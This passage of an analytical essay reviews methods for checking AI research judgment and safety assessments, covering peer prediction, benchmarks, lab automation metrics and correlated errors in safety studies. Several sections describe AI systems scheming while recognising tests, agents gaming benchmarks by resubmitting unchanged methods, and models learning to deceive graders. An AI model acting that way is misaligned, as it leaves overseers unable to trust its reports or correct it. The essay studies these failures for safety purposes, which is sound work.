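Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it reveals about other people's answers. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply to language models, several models answer the same question. A separate predictor model then estimates the probability that one of them, the target, would give the answer it gave. The predictor does this once without help and once after reading the answer of another model, the source. The source's score is

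ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer).

The source scores 0.92 if reading its answer raises the probability from 20 to 50 percent, and -0.69 if reading it lowers the probability from 20 to 10 percent. The models being scored take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average as a source.

This method rewards truthfulness because honest answers all depend on the same facts. If the other models answer honestly, an honest and informative answer gives the predictor information about those facts, and so about the other answers. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method doesn't require a model to match anyone else's answer. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a detailed correct solution can help predict mistaken ones. A mathematical proof shows that if everyone starts with the same beliefs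 about how the answers are related, no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. With different starting beliefs, this remains approximately true if there are enough models and predictors drawn from the same population.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions without giving it the correct answers. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. The predictor had only 135 million parameters, but the scores gave a better training signal than a judge model with 7 billion parameters that rated the answers directly.

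Weak predictors often did better than strong ones at exposing deception. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A juror who can't work out the truth alone relies more on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a liar does more damage. This is encouraging for overseeing superhuman systems, whose judges will be weak by comparison. But the experiments used small models answering questions that people had already answered.

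The method can fail when models share errors. In one test with four copies of a model, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller predictor, honest answers still scored better when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The mathematical guarantee covers only a single model lying alone.

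Models can share an error without any intention to deceive. If five of six systems have learned the same false theory from their training data, one system's wrong answer predicts the others' wrong answers well. Suppose the predictor starts with a 50 percent probability that another system will give the popular answer. Reading that answer from one system might raise the probability to 90 percent, for a score of 0.59, while reading the correct answer might lower it to 10 percent, for a score of −1.61. The system with the correct answer could score higher by explaining why the others go wrong, but only if the predictor can use the explanation.

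The method also seems to work worst where researchers most need a substitute. Peer prediction scores had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Researchers could use peer prediction to test a claim of superhuman ability by including answers from leading human experts and checking whether the AI system's answers scored higher. They would then have to rule out that the system had merely become good at predicting what experts say.

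### Trusting a skill to carry over

Another option is to test an AI system on tasks with clear results and assume that its skill extends to similar tasks that lack clear results. Reed doubts that practice carries over in this way. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and some of the best-known gaps in performance between tasks may have another explanation.

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research compared AI systems' time horizons on different kinds of task. For software tasks that need no new ideas and are easy to check with few resources, Greenblatt estimated a time horizon about 20 times as long as for METR's tasks, having expected it to be about four times as long. For typical tasks inside AI companies, the time horizon seemed to be a third to a half as long as for METR's. METR's figure of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would then mean six working weeks on the easily checked software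 tasks and four to six hours on typical tasks inside AI companies.

This looks like strong evidence that skills don't transfer, but Greenblatt's explanation points elsewhere. A cheap check helps twice, because developers can use it in training and the AI system can use it again while it works. A system that can write its own tests can keep finding and fixing its mistakes for weeks. Greenblatt distinguishes three groups of tasks:

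- tasks that an AI system can check for itself as it works
- tasks that developers can check for training, but the system can't easily check for itself
- tasks that are harder for anyone to check

Greenblatt thinks the gap between the first two groups is much larger than the gap between the last two. If so, models lose most of their advantage when they can't test their own work, and much less when they move to tasks that developers couldn't check in training. That would be fairly encouraging evidence that skills learned on tasks developers can check transfer to tasks they can't.

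Greenblatt's experience with AI systems' judgment is less encouraging. The biggest obstacle to automating small safety research projects was that the systems made poor choices or mistook bad work for good. Greenblatt could often compensate only by having them do more low-value work. On a difficult AI research task, the system was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt believes taste transfers poorly between fields and improves more slowly than general ability. These are one researcher's impressions of models that are no longer the newest.

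METR (2025) found a similar problem in programming. On 18 real tasks from two large software projects, AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects couldn't easily use as is, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality. The agents were better at making code work, which is what benchmarks usually check, than at making it ready to use.

In studies of research taste, GPT-5.4 predicted citations almost as well as a model trained for the purpose, but general models did much worse at predicting benchmark winners and journal tiers than models trained for those tasks. Success at one form of judgment is therefore a poor guide to success at another that looks similar.

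Developers could measure how much a model's performance depends on checking its work by removing the check from tasks that have one. For example, they could ask a model to write a large program without running any code, then run the tests themselves. TasteVal did something similar for experiments by hiding the score, which roughly halved both models' compute multipliers. If a system still outperformed the best people on many kinds of task under these conditions, it would be reasonable to expect some lead on tasks that have no check. There would be less reason to expect a lead on decisions that play out over ten years, because the test tasks all have to finish much sooner.

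### What benchmarks must give up

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) discusses relaxing one of the four features of classic benchmarks and offers suggestions for each. The choice of feature affects what a benchmark can show about superhuman ability.

Tests that don't rely on text can measure skills in which models are weaker. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models to find the step in the instructions that first used each part. The best models scored around 40 percent. Such a test shows where models lag behind people, so it is of little use for confirming that they are ahead. Longer tasks can still have a clear winner, as in a series of card games where a player has to learn from one game to the next. Models can then be compared with the best human players.

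Epoch suggests that designers who give up easy grading use the judges that professions already have. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch proposes doing the same with law review articles, conference paper awards and short-story contests. Contests assemble judges every year, which makes it easier to test newer models than with a panel recruited for one study. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares language models with experts on executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes less and less feasible once researchers lose access to the original experts. However, winning a contest shows only that the judges preferred the work, and judges may change their standards from year to year.

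The remaining choice is to set tasks that no human expert can do. Epoch AI collects mathematics problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a computer can check. It also recommends optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, because scores can keep rising past the best human result. Both kinds of task can show superhuman ability directly because their results can be checked. Research taste and strategy can't readily be checked this way, so a high score supports a claim about them only if the skill carries over.

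### Which tests can support a claim

| Test | Could it refute a superhuman claim? | Could it support one? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | Yes, if the work is bad enough for the judge to notice | No |
| Weaker judge corrected with true labels | Yes | Yes, but the true labels do most of the work |
| Consistency test | Only if the errors are large or frequent | No |
| Peer prediction | Weakly | Weakly, where errors are mostly independent |
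| Related tasks with known results | Weakly | Yes, as far as skill carries over |
| Open problem with a checkable solution | No, since human experts have failed too | Yes, for that kind of problem |
| Contest with blind judges | Yes, if the system keeps losing | Only up to the judges' own limit |

An organisation could combine several of these tests, but passing a test that good human experts would also pass is weak evidence that a system is superhuman. Suppose a superhuman system would pass a test 95 percent of the time and a human-level system 80 percent of the time. If the organisation starts with a 10 percent belief that its system is superhuman, one pass raises that to 12 percent and one failure lowers it to 3 percent. Four passes on independent tests like this raise it only to 18 percent. If all four tests have the same blind spot, such as a false theory that both the judges and the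 AI systems have learned, four passes may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

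## How far AI progress depends on skills that cannot be checked

How much an unchecked skill matters to AI progress depends on whether AI research relies on it. Research taste, the allocation of computing power among projects and forecasts of which methods will still work at a larger scale are inputs to that research. If they are poor, the next model is worse or arrives later. Fiction, persuasion and business advice are products of the research, so a developer could train its next model just as quickly even if its current one gave bad business advice or couldn't be shown to write better novels than people do.

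AI systems could therefore keep improving for years at everything developers can measure without anyone establishing whether they had surpassed the best people at the product skills. The division isn't complete, because a company's strategy affects how much money it has for chips, and a persuasive chief executive raises more. But people already do that work well enough to pay for the current pace of research.

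AI progress could slow if the skills it depends on cannot be checked. Researchers can check a forecast that a method will scale once the large training run finishes, but they usually can't check a decision to give one team a third of the chips, because they can't see what would have happened under a different allocation.

### Taste in models of AI progress

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth consider whether AI systems' improvements to AI software could become self-sustaining, so that capabilities rise rapidly even if the number of chips stays the same. A fixed number of chips can run only a limited number of experiments, so choosing better experiments is one of the few ways to learn faster.

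Taste is central to the AI Futures Model, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, once AI has fully automated coding in the model, the speed of further progress depends heavily on how quickly taste improves as AI systems become more capable. In what the group calls a taste-only singularity, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of the speed of AI research arrive sooner than the last.

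A simplified calculation shows when this could happen. Suppose the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before because the easy ideas go first. If each doubling also makes the AI researchers' taste 2.5 times as good, the next one takes 2/2.5, or 80 percent, as long. If the first doubling takes a year, an endless series of them takes only

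1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

Some physical limit would stop the series, but progress before then would be extremely fast. If each doubling instead makes taste only 1.6 times as good, the next doubling takes 25 percent longer, and progress slows down. The forecast depends on whether this number is above or below 2, and until recently forecasters had to estimate it from expert judgment.

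### Putting TasteVal's result into the models

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since GPT-5.2's release, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply about 8 points per doubling. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that figure with their own measurement and ran the AI Futures Model 10,000 times.

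| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date for superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. It makes several assumptions:

- The trend since GPT-5.2 continues for as long as the forecast needs it.
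- Kinds of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as quickly.
- Taste improves as quickly in frontier research, which uses many chips and gives slower, noisier results, as it does on eight tasks that each use one chip.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

TasteVal's result is also compatible with the figure it replaced, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. Small differences in this rate become large over a long extrapolation. If models gain another 40 points, taste improves about 415-fold at 4.6 points per doubling, 32-fold at 8 points, and about sixfold at the rate before GPT-5.2.

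The assumption about problem choice looks especially doubtful. In Hall and Myers' study of political science, the leading models overtook a prominent researcher at designing studies, but mostly not at choosing important questions. If problem choice doubles only every 15.7 points, as experimental taste once did, and overall taste is the geometric mean of the two, then overall taste would double every 7.1 points, close to what Kokotajlo assumed before TasteVal.

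The extrapolation could also be too cautious. For instance, AI companies may not yet train models specifically for experimental taste, and progress could speed up if they began.

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their result to *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could sustain algorithmic progress on its own. In that model, the logarithm of effective research effort must rise by more than 0.154 for each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual rise at about 0.09, but left out taste. TasteVal's rate adds up to

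ln 2 / 4.6 ≈ 0.151

per point, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to experiments under AI direction.

Whether the total is enough for progress to sustain itself depends on how much research benefits from better researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put that parameter between 0.15 and 0.3. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself whenever the parameter is above about 0.21. If a third of the spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. The strongest result therefore requires a laboratory to hand over all its research decisions to AI, which would be reckless without good evidence that the AI makes them well.

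### The case that measurable targets are enough

A laboratory could gather that evidence as it goes, by letting an AI system choose experiments and keeping only the changes that improve a metric. For pretraining, the metric is loss, the logarithm of perplexity. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it lets researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve a month after OpenAI published its own, and both show loss falling over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how fast they advance.

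Cost per token is even easier to check. If engineers cut the cost of generating a million tokens by 10 percent without changing the model's answers, they can see the saving on the bill. Ten such cuts in a row reduce the cost to 35 percent of the original, so the same chips can run almost three times as many AI researchers.

Much of the remaining work is software, which developers can test by running it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's agents have taken over part of the work of fixing research infrastructure. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. This is useful evidence because it is based on what researchers did rather than their opinion of the agents.

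Guessing which approach will prove the Riemann hypothesis takes exceptional taste, but the proof checker Lean could verify a finished proof mechanically. A system without that taste could therefore try hundreds of approaches that fail before finding one that works, as long as it had enough compute. AI research could work similarly wherever failed experiments take little time and compute.

On this view, poor taste in choosing experiments slows progress without making it uncertain. A laboratory that runs 1,000 experiments a year gets 50 improvements if one in 20 succeeds, and 10 if one in 100 does. Either way, it can measure each improvement without anyone having to certify the taste behind it.

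### The case that they are not enough

A failed frontier training run can tie up a large share of a company's chips, far more computing power than a failed attempt at a proof uses. Laboratories therefore have to choose most changes by testing them on smaller models, and those results may not hold at full scale. For example, the optimizers that Wen, Hall and colleagues tested lost most of their advantage as models grew.

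Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a change at several model sizes and extending the trend. Suppose one change saves 40 percent of the computing at 100 million parameters and 10 percent at a billion, while another saves 5 percent at the smaller size and 10 percent at the larger. The savings are equal at a billion parameters, but the trends suggest that the second change would save more in a much larger model. Researchers still have to judge how far to trust a trend based on two points. The large training run will test that judgment, but a company may do only a few such runs a year, and each one combines many changes.

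Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of modern training because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A laboratory could make its agents far more useful without changing their pretraining loss. Laboratories measure progress from reinforcement learning mainly with benchmarks, but benchmark gains may not make agents more useful in practice. Reed gives the example of code that passes SWE-bench but that maintainers would reject.

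Different ways of combining benchmarks can also give different answers. METR, which had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that the scores of earlier Anthropic models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the second case, benchmarks would exaggerate other companies' progress relative to Anthropic's, so someone has to judge which explanation is right before using the scores to compare companies.

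OpenAI expects the tasks that AI automates least to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Suppose researchers spend 20 percent of their time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and AI does the other 80 percent eight times as fast. They then work

1 / (0.20 + 0.80/8) ≈ 3.3

times as fast. Even if the other work took no time at all, they could be only five times as fast. Measurable improvements in coding would keep arriving, but they would contribute less and less to the pace of research.

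There are already signs of such a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hiring managers now put more emphasis on judgment and autonomy than on technical expertise. But a shortage of attention differs from a shortage of taste, because reliable tests of the work would let employees safely skip much of the reading.

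### How laboratories measure their own automation

If AI companies could measure how much of their research AI does, they could see whether judgment was holding AI back. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. For the estimate, Anthropic's own models rated how far AI had automated each of the over sixty research tasks on Epoch AI's list, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

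Rating who led a piece of research depends on judgment, even though the result looks like a measurement. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has become unstable, and Claude traces the problem to a corrupted file after twenty tests. Raters could disagree about who led the work, and no later event would show who was right. One might say Claude led because it chose every test, while another might say the researcher led by recognising that the instability was worth investigating.

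The choice of weights matters as much as the ratings. For example, if AI leads 15 of 60 tasks, it leads 25 percent of the list. But it leads 50 percent of the work by hours if those tasks used to take half of the staff's time, and only 10 percent by value if they produce a tenth of the improvement in new models.

A model that rates its own work, or a closely related model's, may also miss the kinds of errors it tends to make. Human ratings of a sample would reveal some errors, but they are opinions too. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is probably more informative than the 26 percent alone, because a consistent bias would affect both figures. That argument fails if Anthropic's newer models rate more generously than its older ones.

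OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list, but to classify the tokens its agents generate. High-level planning made up a minimal share of them. The company says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. However, tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to abandon a research programme can be written in one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of tokens.

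Staff surveys are another common source of evidence. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much its model Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower. The company also says that an eightfold rise in code per developer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

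An earlier survey had far fewer respondents but carried more weight. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees when it assessed its models' research abilities for its February 2026 risk report. METR recommended a larger sample, different wording and more finely graded answer options. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about 17 percent of the staff could plausibly disagree.

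Even an accurate survey would not show how much faster AI was progressing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and it understands the AI Futures Project's figure to be about eight. The table shows what each estimate implies for a fourfold speed-up, assuming that every doubling of researchers' speed multiplies progress by the same amount.

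| Source of the estimate | Speed-up needed to double progress | Progress with a fourfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5x | 1.8x |
| AI Futures Project | 8x | 1.6x |
| Anthropic | About 40x | 1.3x |

The estimates differ because people disagree about how much other factors, such as computing power, limit research, and a survey of productivity can't settle that.

Anthropic has also tested taste more directly, by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If the score measures agreement with the researcher, it penalises Claude when its judgment is better than the researcher's, a flaw TASTE shares. If someone instead decided which step was better,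 the score depends on that person's taste, unless they carried out both steps.

Outside evaluators face similar difficulties. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but considers that figure very uncertain. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

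A laboratory could measure AI's effect on research progress by randomly choosing some projects to go without AI and comparing their progress with that of the rest. But the researchers who rely most on AI might refuse to take part, and the experiment would then miss the largest effects.

### Telling a shortage of taste from a shortage of chips

Slow AI progress alone doesn't show whether research taste or computing power is the limit. Better taste reduces the computing power needed, so it is especially valuable when chips are scarce.

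A laboratory could separate the effects of taste and computing by running many similar projects with the same programmers. It would randomly give some projects twice the chips and others a better researcher to choose the experiments. Taste would be the limit if the better researcher nearly doubled the pace and the extra chips made little difference, and computing would be the limit if only the chips helped. If both helped about equally, taste and computing would multiply each other, as TasteVal assumes. Such projects cost little at TasteVal's scale when AI systems do the research, but the answer could be different for frontier models.

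In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but researchers quickly moved other work onto chips, making up for about 85 percent of the drop. They evidently had experiments waiting, which suggests that computing was scarce. This doesn't show that the experiments were good, since a laboratory with poor research taste could fill its chips just as fast.

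Anthropic's acceleration suggests that labour also limits AI progress. Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos's strong results might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute. According to a summary by Globaia, METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration it measured. METR attributed the AI-driven part mainly to AI helping researchers, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Much of the gain so far may therefore have come from getting more work done, with people still making the main research decisions.

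The clearest sign that taste had been limiting AI progress would be faster progress after a laboratory let a model choose its experiments. Suppose a model with a compute multiplier of 2.3 chose all of them, while the laboratory added no chips and its programmers worked no faster. If TasteVal's results carry over to frontier research and progress depends mainly on experiments, the laboratory should improve its models up to 2.3 times as fast. If the pace stayed the same, either the model's taste did not carry over or taste had not been the limit. The laboratory could find out which by having the model and its best researchers work separately on the same frontier problems with equal computing power.

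## Whether alignment research suffers more from unchecked errors

Alignment research could suffer more than capabilities research even if errors became equally hard to catch in both fields. When a model chooses capabilities experiments badly, progress slows, and people can go back to choosing the experiments themselves. But if a laboratory wrongly concludes that a powerful new system is safe, it may never get a chance to correct the mistake.

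### A probability that has to be right

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The estimate has to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1 percent chance of scheming really is scheming. In the programme they describe, each generation of AI systems helps to assess its successor, which then joins the research, so the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the successor's work.

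Estimating that probability requires deciding how much proxies, such as honesty tests and examinations of a model's internal activity, reveal about a system that could do serious harm, and combining many such results into one number. Bowkis and colleagues consider both tasks hard to supervise. Their argument doesn't depend on AI systems sabotaging the research, because honest systems could also produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

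They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Suppose a model's early papers contain 100 errors, and reviewers notice 80 of them. Training the model to win the reviewers' approval could remove those 80 and leave the other 20, so the papers would look flawless to the reviewers. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers may not think to look for. For example, a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the system being tested.

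AI-written capabilities research would have the same faults, but researchers are more likely to discover an error there later, when a model trained on the mistaken idea performs badly. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out that capabilities researchers can usually get such feedback safely.

### Five studies that share an assumption

Suppose a new system has a 20 percent chance of scheming, and five studies find no sign of it. The studies use different methods, but they all assume that the system can't tell when researchers are testing it. There is a 10 percent chance that a scheming system can tell, in which case it passes all five. Otherwise, each study has an independent 20 percent chance of missing the scheming. A system that isn't scheming always passes.

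Taken alone, each study misses a scheming system with probability

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28.

An assessor who knows this figure but treats the studies as independent will calculate the chance that all five miss as 0.28⁵, or 0.17 percent. The assessor will then put the chance that the system is scheming at 0.04 percent. But the true chance that all five miss is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20⁵ ≈ 0.10,

which makes the chance of scheming 2.4 percent, 57 times as high. The assessor was right about the reliability of every study and still reached a dangerously wrong conclusion.

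| Studies that find nothing | Chance of scheming if the studies were independent | True chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 20 | Less than one in a billion | 2.4% |

Fifteen more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the chance, but one study that didn't depend on the shared assumption would reduce it from 2.4 to 0.7 percent, even if that study also missed 28 percent of scheming systems.

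Engineers have long faced this problem with safety-critical software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers a safety argument that gives 81 percent confidence, partly because its main assumption has a 10 percent chance of being false. Adding a second argument of equal strength raises confidence to 89.1 percent if the two arguments' assumptions are independent, but leaves it at 81 percent if the assumptions are always true or false together.

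The difficulty is to know how much the evidence overlaps. AI systems will probably review much of it, and their errors overlap a great deal. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as

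*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were worth only 1.4. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors.

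Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes. That works for ordinary answers, but nobody has trusted examples that show whether future systems are scheming. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a consistency check that detects any AI overseer that accepts both a claim and its logical opposite. But if two overseers accept the same false claim and reject its opposite, the check misses the error.

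Overlap can also make an argument stronger than it looks. Suppose a safety argument has 50 parts, all of which must be true, and assessors are 99 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, assessors can be only about 61 percent sure of the whole argument, but if the doubts all come from one underlying doubt, they can be 99 percent sure. Assessors therefore need to know how the evidence overlaps and how the argument uses it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety arguments. Thirteen had a negative view of methods that put a number on that confidence, and only one had a positive view. Current methods may be unable to produce the calibrated probability that Bowkis and colleagues ask for, even when people do all the research.

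### Whether researchers can try again

A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith argues that if relying on flawed AI work leaves a critical flaw in a safety case, the developer might not get to try again, whereas a developer whose training run is ruined can start another.

Suppose AI development goes through ten generations, and in each one the capabilities team and the alignment team each have an independent 10 percent chance of making a serious error that nobody catches in time. A capabilities team that repeats every failed training run will need about 11 runs instead of 10. The chance that the alignment team makes no such error in ten assessments is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the error rate is 1 percent, the capabilities team needs almost no extra runs, but the alignment team still has nearly a 10 percent chance of getting at least one assessment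 wrong.

This calculation overstates the difference if developers can recover from some wrong assessments. They can withdraw a scheming system that is too weak to resist. Carlsmith thinks researchers may even be able to experiment on a superintelligence if it lacks the means to take over as soon as it exists. Most alignment research also happens well before anyone decides to deploy a system. If a method for reducing deception works on only one benchmark, researchers have lost some time but can try another method.

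An alignment team can also choose which kind of mistake to risk. Rejecting a safe system wastes time, but approving a scheming one could be disastrous, so the team might not let agreement between studies raise its confidence unless it can show that the studies are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which testing provides 95 percent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis provides 90 percent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 percent. If the analysis rules out only problems that testing already ruled out, confidence stays at 95 percent.

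Their own rule is harsher. If assessors are only 90 percent sure that the two kinds of evidence are independent, the rule multiplies 99.5 percent by 0.9 and gives about 89.5 percent, which is less than testing alone would give. A laboratory that followed such cautious rules would avoid much of its risk of disaster but would be delayed, and it might not accept the delay if competitors were close behind.

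### Help from other fields

Alignment and capabilities research share some of their hardest problems, such as choosing research directions. The best evidence for that choice in alignment research so far is expert opinion, as in TASTE. Bowkis and colleagues add that someone must judge whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Overlooking a promising direction slows a capabilities laboratory's progress, while overlooking a way in which systems can fail may make an alignment laboratory's safety assessment wrong. But a better method of judging research directions would help both fields.

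Carlsmith takes some comfort from commercial demand. Companies want AI systems that can design products, plan business strategy and look for cancer treatments. None of these tasks has a simple metric, so companies will probably put a lot of effort into developing ways to evaluate the work, and alignment researchers could then use those methods.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes finding two very different figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling molecules. The commenter believes that one experiment rested on a false assumption and measured something else, in which case repeating the experiments would just reproduce both figures. Companies that sell AI systems to biologists will want those systems to notice such mistakes. Alignment researchers need the same skill to notice when an honesty test measures something other than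 honesty.

The commenter also cautions that although a researcher can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper has missed a particular idea, they cannot check its claim that nothing is missing. Safety assessments depend heavily on assurances that nothing is missing.

Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each problem, five agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, but not on another benchmark that the researchers kept hidden.

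On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, because they could refine their methods over many attempts while the researchers could not, and because their result was the best of roughly 150.

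The experiment also shows why checks matter. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, including runs in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. The hidden benchmark made it much harder to mistake such tricks for progress. But Chen and colleagues caution that their findings don't directly apply to overall alignment. Making a small model less deceptive on several tests is useful, but someone must still judge what those tests reveal about a much more capable system.

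Carlsmith gives two reasons why commercial demand is only partly reassuring. First, during very rapid progress, companies may concentrate on automating capabilities research and leave sciences such as biology until later, so methods for judging harder work could arrive with too little time left to use them for alignment. Second, companies may not develop better evaluation methods at all, and may instead rely on skills carrying over from tasks with precise metrics. That might require models that are more powerful, and perhaps more likely to scheme, than alignment researchers had hoped to use.

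Commercial judges may also provide less independent evidence than their variety suggests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a different kind of commercial judge. Their errors were correlated, even with each company's more expensive version. A business can tolerate this if customers soon complain about the mistakes that all its judges miss, but an alignment team can't count on a similar warning before deployment.

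### When a capabilities error is costly or hidden

Some errors in capabilities research would also be hard to undo. Suppose a company spends a year's computing budget on one training run because a new method did well on small models. If the model is poor, the company has no budget left for another attempt that year, and a competitor may overtake it permanently. If the model is fairly good, the company may never find out that a method it rejected would have produced a much better one.

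The field could still recover, because a competitor might use the rejected method and build the better model. This depends on companies making different choices. If they all take advice from AI systems that make the same errors, as the leading models did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, every company could make the same mistake and no competitor would expose it. Capabilities research would then be much more like alignment research, with widespread agreement and no outcome to show that it is wrong.

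Even then, a shared mistake about alignment would probably do more harm than one about capabilities, because it could leave the world with powerful systems that people can no longer control. A shared mistake about capabilities makes AI systems weaker than they could have been, and researchers can correct it whenever someone tries the alternative.

A hidden capabilities error can also become an alignment problem. A change to training might raise benchmark scores by teaching a model to cheat in ways that graders miss. The capabilities team would count this as an improvement and pass the model on to the safety team. If the safety team missed the cheating too, the laboratory would deploy a model that had learned to deceive its graders.

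### Testing whether better methods transfer

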